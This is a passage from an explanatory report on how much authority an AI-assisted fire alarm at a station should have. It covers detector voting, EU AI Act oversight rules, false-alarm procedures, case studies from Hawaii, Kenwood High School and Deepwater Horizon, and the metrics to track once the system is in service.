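Another way to reduce false alarms is to install three detectors and sound the alarm when at least two agree. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. Suppose that each detector gives a false signal on 1% of days. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that at least two do so on the same day is:

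3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

This is about 33 times better than one detector. But the detectors may share a power supply or a software fault, which could make all three fail together. This is a common-cause failure. Engineers allow for it with a beta factor, the share of each detector's failures that affect all the detectors at once. If a tenth of the false signals share a cause, the sum has two parts:

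1. All three detectors give a shared false signal on 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of days.
2. Each gives a false signal of its own on the other 0.9%, and at least two coincide on about 3 × 0.009² = 0.024% of days.

The total is about 0.12%, four times the result for independent detectors, and most of it comes from the shared faults. Adding detectors can't bring it below 0.1%. With five detectors and a rule that three must agree, the total would still be about 0.10%. If the station reduced the shared fraction from a tenth to a fiftieth, for instance by using separate power supplies, the total for the original three detectors would fall to about 0.05%.

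The voting rule also affects misses. The next table assumes that each detector misses 2% of fires and that a tenth of each kind of error comes from a cause the detectors share.

| Rule | False alarms, % of days | Misses, % of fires |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Either of two | 1.9 | 0.23 |
| Both of two | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| Two of three | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Engineers like two-out-of-three voting because it improves on a single detector in both columns. It also lets staff remove one detector for repair without losing the alarm, as long as the panel switches to a suitable rule for the remaining two.

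IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating the beta factor, which typically gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. Those figures cover equipment faults but not smoke from a hot brake, which can trip three healthy detectors. For that cause, the shared fraction could be 80% or more, and voting would hardly help. Distance between sensors doesn't guarantee independence either, since three ShakeAlert stations shared a communications fault in the system's false alert in Nevada.

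Different kinds of detector are less likely to err for the same reason. The station could give a smoke detector, a heat detector and the camera model one vote each and require two votes to sound the alarm, so that the model could neither sound it nor block it alone. But a smouldering fire may produce little heat for several minutes, and a fire that only the camera can see would get no alarm until another detector responded. Waiting for a second vote also takes time from the operator. If it takes another 30 seconds, the operator has 60 seconds instead of 90.

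### Which alarms the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its main safety duties, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. A plain smoke detector with a fixed threshold probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so if a station keeps the detector separate from the model, the Act may apply only to the model.

A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

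Railways aren't on that list. An AI system that controls the fire alarm in a data centre can therefore be high-risk under Annex III, while the same system in a station with 600 people on one platform is not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that AI in rail systems may be high-risk under Annex I instead.

That route leads to weaker duties because the EU's main law on rail equipment is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in that section. Article 14, on human oversight, isn't one of them, though EU lawmakers are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write future rail rules. The rail law leaves out metros, so an underground station on a metro line may not come under either route. Its alarm would still have to meet national fire and railway law.

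Even in the listed sectors, the Commission would count a system as high-risk only if the organization using it is one that a national government has formally identified as a critical entity. A supplier may not know whether a customer has that status. The Commission suggests that the supplier can build the system to the high-risk standard anyway, or the customer can require this in the contract without giving the reason.

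### Warning, controlling and dispatching

According to the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a supplier can't take it out of that class just by requiring human involvement. A company that sells an AI fire alarm controller to a data centre therefore can't change the controller's classification by adding an "approve" button.

But the European Commission's examples distinguish systems that act from systems that only inform. The table combines examples from the draft and the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

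| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Warns grid operators of a likely power cut | No | The operators act, and other safeguards exist |
| Patrols a heating plant and reports what it detects | No | It can't intervene |
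| Triggers or clearly recommends sending crews to a wildfire | Yes | It helps decide when and where emergency services go |
| Interprets weather risks so that commanders can place crews in advance | Exempt | It only prepares for a human assessment |

The Commission points out that a wrong warning wouldn't itself cause a power cut, but this reasoning doesn't transfer well to fires. It addresses false alarms but not missed fires, which matter more if staff rely on the system and have stopped watching the cameras.

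The examples are also hard to reconcile with each other. Software that looks for anomalies in power-grid data is classed as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but as low-risk when a person checks the anomalies. A system that recognizes heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk even though the bridge can operate without it, while other systems are not classed as high-risk partly because the infrastructure can operate without them.

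The criteria in the draft guidelines also include direct protection of the infrastructure's "physical integrity", whereas Recital 55 mentions the health and safety of people as an alternative. An evacuation alarm protects people by getting them out but does little to protect the building. The draft's fire alarm example suggests that the Commission doesn't mean to exclude such alarms, but a supplier could exploit the wording.

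The draft dates from May 2026, and in July the EU changed the definition that the draft interprets. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. On a natural reading, this could include an advisory system that staff have come to rely on.

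An independent backup, such as a smoke detector, could help to keep the adviser out of the high-risk class as well as making it safer, because the Commission wants assessors to consider whether another system would prevent the harm if the AI failed. None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that it isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

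Emergency dispatch has its own entry, point 5(d) of Annex III, which could apply to the station because it isn't limited to particular sectors. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A system that only reports an emergency isn't covered unless its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. If the station's system calls the police and they decide how to respond, it probably isn't covered. If it chose or recommended which fire crew should come, it would probably be high-risk.

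Human control also makes little difference to whether software is high-risk. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that analyses waiting emergency calls and flags those that seem life-threatening, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Software that only transcribes the calls is not high-risk.

### Whether human oversight means approving each alarm

For the high-risk systems it covers, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each alarm. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires designers to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", a phrase that implies not every action needs approval.

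The strongest evidence is in the article's last paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The lawmakers therefore knew how to require confirmation before action, but they did so for this kind of system and not for fire alarms.

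However, Article 14 could reasonably be read strictly, as requiring that the operator have a chance to intervene before the siren sounds. It requires that people be able to override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation", and nobody can reverse an evacuation once 600 people are on the stairs. But the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and its aim is to reduce risks to health and safety. Making people wait beside a fire for an approval would work against that aim. A veto window would satisfy the strict reading in most cases, if the time budget allows one.

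Article 14 also gives no special status to human approval. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations. A log of approvals would therefore be poor evidence of effective oversight if the operator gave them out of habit.

Article 14 requires the "stop" button to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Silence alone isn't a safe state for a fire alarm, so the station's button should stop the learned model from starting new alarms but leave the simple detector connected to the sirens. It shouldn't silence an alarm that is already sounding, because that needs a separate decision by the operator.

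If the alarm works automatically when nobody is on duty in the control room, it isn't obvious that people are overseeing the system while it is in use. Article 14 doesn't require them to be in the building, so an operator at another station who can see the system's status and intervene might be enough, though no court has decided this.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

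If a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private operator could install a system in 2027 and avoid the duties for years, until an upgrade counted as a significant change. This might discourage the operator from replacing a poor detection model with a better one.

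Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. For now, a supplier has no harmonized standard on oversight to follow and will need test results from operators to show that they can oversee an alarm effectively.

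## Handling false alarms without disabling the system

Any station that lets its system sound the alarm should expect false alarms. With false warnings on 0.5% of ordinary days, the imaginary station would get about 1.8 a year, with about an 84% chance of at least one in a year. If the people who run the station haven't planned how to handle a false alarm, they will have to decide while several hundred passengers stand in the street. Afterwards they may find it easier to disconnect the alarm than to fix the cause.

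### What to prepare before the first false alarm

Staff need separate procedures for silencing, cancelling and correcting an alarm. Silencing stops the sirens. A cancellation withdraws the alarm, so that the system stops sending it and nobody starts a new response. A correction tells the people who have already received the alarm that there is no emergency, since a cancellation on the operator's screen does not reach those already responding.

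The station should name the people who may cancel an alarm, probably the operator on duty and one deputy. They need evidence from outside the system to cancel it, such as a call from somebody standing beside the detector. Other staff should tell the operator if they doubt an alarm, and should check with the operator before acting on one more than a few minutes old.

The correction has to reach everyone who got the alarm, and some of them will have moved. A list made in advance saves the operator from having to remember them all:

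| Who got the alarm | How they got it | How they get the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers still inside | Sirens and a recorded message | A recorded message on the same loudspeakers |
| Passengers who have left | Sirens and a recorded message | Staff or a loudspeaker at each exit |
| Staff | Pagers | Pagers, and each person acknowledges it |
| Drivers of held trains | Signals and radio | Radio first, then signals |
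| Fire service and police | A call to their control room | A second call, and the control room confirms that it has told the crews |
| People elsewhere | Posts by passengers | A post from the station's own account |

The station can record both messages beforehand. While staff are checking, the message could be, "We are checking the alarm. Please stay outside." Once they finish, it could be, "There is no fire. Smoke from a train's brakes set off the alarm. You can now come back in." The second message is also an all-clear, so somebody has to walk round the station before the operator plays it.

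Finally, the station needs a log of every warning, who decided what and when, and what staff found. Within a week of each false alarm, somebody who doesn't manage the system should review the entry with the operator and assign any repair to a named person, with a deadline.

### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to take shelter. There was no missile, and no sensor or computer had reported one.

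*FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how a night-shift supervisor tested the incoming day shift by playing them a recording over the phone. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." The other workers understood that it was a drill, but the employee at the alert terminal later claimed to have thought it was real.

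Nobody was supervising that employee. An official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, told senators that the day supervisor had misunderstood which shift would do the drill and wasn't in the room (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

Staff noticed the mistake at 8.10, when the alert appeared on their own phones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). The correction took much longer:

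| Time | What the agency did | Who could then know the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| 8.12 | Cancelled the alert, so that no more phones would receive it | The agency's staff |
| 8.20 | Announced the mistake on social media | People who saw the post |
| 8.26 | Tried to reach FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and left a message | No one new |
| 8.30 | Reached FEMA and got advice on the right kind of message | No one new |
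| 8.45 | Sent a correction to phones, televisions and radios | Most people who had received the alert |

The correction came 38 minutes after the alert and 33 minutes after the cancellation. The agency didn't need FEMA's permission to send it. Staff told the inspector general that they knew this but wanted advice because the original alert was so serious. Even after they got the advice, the correction took another 15 minutes. An agency official later described sending it "remotely by myself after building a template message". A template built the year before would have saved at least some of that time.

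The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, and concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. The two main gaps McGinnis identified were that one person could send a live missile alert alone and that the drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

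The FCC recommended that at least two authorized people check any alert that would reach a large part of the population. It also wanted agencies to practise in a closed test system, make live and test screens look clearly different, and send corrections over the same channels as the false alert. It advised removing the words "This is not a drill" from missile drills, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

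A second approval would very probably have stopped this alert, because only one person believed in the missile. It would help less if both people had misheard the same recording, a common-cause failure. Requiring two approvals also makes a real alert less likely to go out. If two operators each independently failed to answer 30% of warnings, both would answer only 49% of the time. The two-person rule therefore suits an alert that a person starts without a warning from the system, especially if other people are always in the room. It would be a poor rule for a fire alarm in a station with one operator.

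Keeping a person in charge of an alarm doesn't prevent false ones, and in Hawaii a person issued the false alert. The state agency's officials told the inspector general that the national alert network had worked flawlessly, since it quickly delivered the message they gave it. According to McGinnis, broadcasters and phone companies can't question an alert. The inspector general was more critical of the software that agencies buy to write their alerts. FEMA required suppliers to show only that the software could send a correctly formatted message. It recommended, but did not require, that users be able to preview or cancel a message. FEMA agreed to make these two features a requirement in its agreements with the agencies.

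### Kenwood High School, October 2025

In Hawaii, officials knew the alert was false but took too long to tell the public. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, officials cancelled a false alert within two minutes and sent a notice, but the principal missed it.

The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in images from existing security cameras. According to *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026), the company's staff review the system's warnings first and forward the ones they think need attention. School safety officials then validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals also get the alerts, but only for their information.

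Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for the evening of 20 October:

1. At 7.04, Omnilert issued an alert about a student outside the school.
2. Between 7.05 and 7.06, two school safety officials and a police representative looked at it and cancelled it.
3. At 7.17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
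4. At 7.23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The 16-year-old student had been eating a bag of crisps. He told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to zoom in. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

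The student's family had alleged racial bias and still suspects it, but the inspector general found no evidence of it. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as the object in it. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school system told investigators that it had trained administrators before turning Omnilert on, but it couldn't produce attendance records.

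The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations to hold training twice a year, review how many people get alerts, and use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. If fewer people get alerts, fewer might act on an old one, but fewer might also notice when an alert is wrongly cancelled.

On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials. They filed the case in the county's circuit court (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). No court has ruled on the allegations that follow. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four, and that the principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert without checking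 whether the alert was still active. According to Matthews, the complaint also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for people to review.

The people who reviewed the alert for the school system quickly reached the right decision. The police still arrived 17 minutes later because the principal could start a police response by phone without knowing about that decision, even though principals had no formal power to validate an alert. A designer who lists who may approve an action should also list everyone who can cause it some other way.

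The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Both measures would help even with a screenshot, which can't update. At the imaginary station, every warning could carry a number and the words "Check the status before acting", and the linked picture could show "Cancelled at 8.22" across the top.

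The committee also recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. The rule is reasonable for a principal who has only the system's picture but would be dangerous for one who has seen a gun, so it should apply only to people relying on the alert itself.

### Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that belonged to the drilling company Transocean. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

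Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that July that the fire and gas alarm had been "inhibited" for about a year. An inhibited detector showed a problem on the control panel but didn't sound the general alarm, the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* explains. Williams had heard that the rig's managers "did not want people to wake up at 3 a.m." because of false alarms. He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) adds that Williams was suing Transocean. He therefore had an interest in the outcome, but he was also describing equipment he maintained.

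Transocean replied that the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms, and that its staff had tested them, had not bypassed them, and monitored them from the bridge. A person there sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. The company defended this as a way to prevent unnecessary alarms and argued that "repeated false alarms increase risk and decrease rig safety". It also released an inspection report, dated a week before the disaster, that listed the detection systems as in good condition.

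gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), from a shipping news site, quotes the US Coast Guard's finding that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or not working at the time of the accident. The Coast Guard also found that the crew didn't sound the general alarm after two gas detectors activated, although standard procedure required it, and suggested that the presence of visiting executives might explain this.

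gCaptain objects that the last point is only an opinion, and that inhibiting detectors is normal in places such as a welding shop or a cabin where steam from a shower can set one off. The bridge still sees the signal. The site had confidential help from Transocean employees with its review, but this objection is partly right. A detector that trips whenever somebody has a shower gives very little evidence of a fire.

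Williams and Transocean both describe detectors that reported to the bridge and a general alarm that a person had to sound. They disagree about whether this arrangement, advice only in the terms used for the station, was a fault or a choice. It could have been a reasonable choice if somebody had worked out how long the crew would have to decide during a gas leak and tested whether they would decide in time. But the reason Williams heard for it was about sleep. An automatic alarm might not have saved any of the 11 who died, because the explosion might have come too soon.

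Inhibiting detectors is an informal way of taking authority away from a machine. Suppose the staff of the imaginary station get tired of evacuations and inhibit its automatic alarm. The station now depends on its operator, though the staff might think they have only changed a setting. If the operator leaves 30% of warnings unanswered and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones among the rest, as before, the share of emergencies that get no alarm rises from 2% to about 38%. If staff inhibit the alarm for only a tenth of the time, the average share is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 38% = 5.6%, nearly three times the original 2%.

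Forbidding staff to inhibit anything would probably make matters worse, because somebody who can't use the official switch may put a bag over the detector, and then even the operator gets no warning. The station could instead attach conditions to it:

- Staff inhibit one detector at a time, and the system records who did it and why.
- The setting ends by itself after a few hours or when the shift changes.
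- The operator's screen shows every inhibited detector all the time.
- If a second detector responds, the alarm sounds even if staff have inhibited the first.
- When staff inhibit the same detector three times, an engineer has to move it or replace it with a different type.

The fourth condition would have mattered on Deepwater Horizon, where two gas detectors activated. The last condition deals with the cause of the false alarms. For example, a heat detector in a room with a shower might end them without leaving the people asleep there unprotected.

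### Whether people stop responding

Transocean's defence relied on the common belief that each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next one. Officials expressed the same worry after the Hawaii alert. The head of the FCC's public safety bureau told Congress 24 days later that "this cry of 'wolf' damaged the credibility of alert messaging", but gave no measurements (Fowlkes, 2018, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*).

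Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and their results conflict. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people who expected an electric shock and then heard that it was cancelled showed less fear at the next threat. But people may still act when they are less afraid, and most of the evidence about what they do comes from weather warnings.

The most worrying result comes from a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly large difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but that their estimates of how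 often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rates. A false-alarm rate that people haven't noticed seems unlikely to change what they do, so something else about those counties may explain at least part of the result.

Other studies find little or no effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2019 and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents whom officials had told to evacuate before two hurricanes in 1996. The first evacuation, which turned out to be unnecessary for many of them, had little influence on what they did the second time.

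Professionals can also tolerate many false alarms. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions between aircraft at American air traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings responded to fewer warnings overall, but showed no sign of ignoring the real ones or reacting more slowly. They could see the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the warning came.

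The findings may differ because people respond to more than the record of past alarms. People can see that a hurricane was dangerous even if it turns away, and a controller can check a warning at a glance. A passenger who hears a siren on a platform can't see the danger or quickly check the alarm, and a commuter may hear every false alarm at the station. Passengers may therefore be more prone to the cry-wolf effect than people in the studies that found a weaker effect, but nobody seems to have measured this well for stations.

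After the Lahaina fire, Kerber and Alkonis found that the false missile alert had also made some people in Hawaii's emergency agencies reluctant to use the sirens. Police in Baltimore County seem to have reacted the opposite way. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert led a police supervisor to have Parkville High School searched as a precaution, according to a local news story in the AI Incident Database. Police found no threat. People who would be held responsible for a missed threat may keep responding to alarms long after others would have stopped.

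Even a modest cry-wolf effect would matter at the station. Suppose one false alarm makes 10% of passengers ignore alarms for the next year, and each real alarm then prevents 10% less harm. The added cost of that false alarm is:

0.10 × 0.001 × 0.98 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 36 units

The factors are the loss of response, the daily chance of a fire, the share of fires the system detects, the harm of a miss and the number of days. If the evacuation does 1 unit of harm, the total is about 37, just below the 39 at which confirmation becomes better than an automatic alarm. If only 1% of passengers ignore later alarms, the added harm is less than 4 units. The choice could therefore depend on the share of passengers who ignore later alarms, which research hasn't settled.

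In a 1990 review of research on public warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen argued that false alarms need not reduce later response if people understand why they happened. This is a reason for the station's correction to mention the hot brake instead of just announcing that the emergency is over. Giving the probability of an emergency may also help. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt roads after a computer warned of ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

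### What to measure in service

Nobody can learn from false alarms that nobody counts. FEMA's alert network carried more than 36,000 messages between April 2012 and January 2018, but the agency didn't officially track mistakes and usually heard of one only when somebody asked for help. The station should track at least the following:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What should prompt a review |
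|---|---|---|
| False warnings | The log | Five in a year |
| Predictive value | The log, over several years | A fall that rarer fires don't explain |
| Fires and smoke that people found first | Reports from staff and passengers | Any case that the system should have detected |
| Inhibited detectors | Automatic record | Any that stay inhibited past their time limit |
| Unanswered warnings | Unannounced tests | More than the share assumed in the safety case |
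| Slow decisions | Tests and real warnings | Any that takes longer than the time budget allows |
| Time to correction | False alarms and drills | Any group on the list that didn't hear |

The station has to define "false" before it counts false alarms. At Baltimore County's schools, fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert's staff forwarded in two years required a call to the police. In their complaint, the students treat this as a false-alarm rate of over 99%. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The station has the same difficulty when a hot brake sets off the detector, because there is smoke but no fire. The log should record separately whether the detector's reading was right and whether there was an emergency, so that an engineer can see whether to repair the detector or change the rule for sounding the alarm.

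If the software gives a probability, the log should include it too. One alert with a 90% score and no gun doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because one in ten such alerts should be false. If most alerts with that score are false, the scores aren't calibrated, and nobody should use them to set a threshold.

Predictive value also falls when fires become rarer, even if the detectors work as well as before, so the station should consider it alongside the number of false warnings.

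Small numbers make it difficult to tell whether the rate of false warnings has changed. The station gets about six warnings in 1,000 days, of which one is real. A review after five false warnings in a year will seldom be a waste of time, because at the current rate the station will have that many in only about 4% of years. But even if the rate triples, it will have five or more in only about 64% of years, so a year could easily pass without a review.

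Measuring response times requires tests because real warnings are too rare. One unannounced test a week, with the sirens disconnected from the test signal, gives 52 results a year. If operators leave 30% of the tests unanswered, a year of results is enough to estimate that share to within about 12 percentage points. The slowest responses matter more than the average because the station has only 90 seconds for a decision.

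### When to widen or withdraw the machine's authority

The station expects nearly two false warnings a year, so a single one is weak evidence that the system has got worse. A year without any is also weak evidence of improvement, since about one year in six would pass that way even if the system hadn't changed. The people who run the station should therefore set the conditions for a change in advance, so that anger about an evacuation or satisfaction with a quiet year doesn't drive the decision.

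Suppose the platform 2 alarm has a veto window, nobody answers 30% of warnings, and the harms are 50 units for a false alarm, 1,000 for a miss and 100 for the delay in a real emergency. The earlier sums then give two limits:

| False warnings | Arrangement with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| On fewer than about 0.4% of days | Automatic alarm |
| On 0.4% to 2% of days | Veto window |
| On more than about 2% of days | Confirmation |

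Two per cent of days is about seven false warnings a year, so after five in a year the station should look for a fault, but the veto window would still be better than waiting for approval. If surveys or drills suggest that passengers have begun to ignore the alarm, each false alarm does more harm. If that harm is 100 units, the upper limit falls to about one per cent of days, or between three and four false warnings a year.

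Before it makes the alarm automatic, the station should have good evidence that the rate is below the lower limit. A little over two years without a false warning would be enough. The station also needs test fires to show that the system isn't sounding fewer alarms because it misses more fires. A supplier that reduces false alarms by raising the threshold may cause more misses, which take far longer to show up in a log. According to Matthews, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges in another lawsuit that Omnilert failed to detect the gun.

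The station should widen the system's authority one action at a time. A good record with smoke on platform 2 does not justify letting it evacuate people because of crowding. Each change should have an end date, so that somebody has to look at the results before renewing it.

Some events justify withdrawing authority at once, such as a fault that several detectors share or a software update that nobody has tested in the station. The withdrawal should cover only the affected parts of the system. After ShakeAlert's cancelled alert in Nevada, engineers disconnected some of the local stations and left the rest of the system running. Similarly, if the camera model at the imaginary station is at fault, the simple smoke detectors can keep their authority.

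When a system loses the authority to sound an alarm on its own, somebody has to take over that work. If the alarm on platform 2 can no longer sound by itself, the operator can't leave the desk without a replacement, and a member of staff may have to stand on the platform until an engineer has repaired the system. If the station can't spare anyone, it should leave the veto window in place and accept a few more false alarms during the repair.
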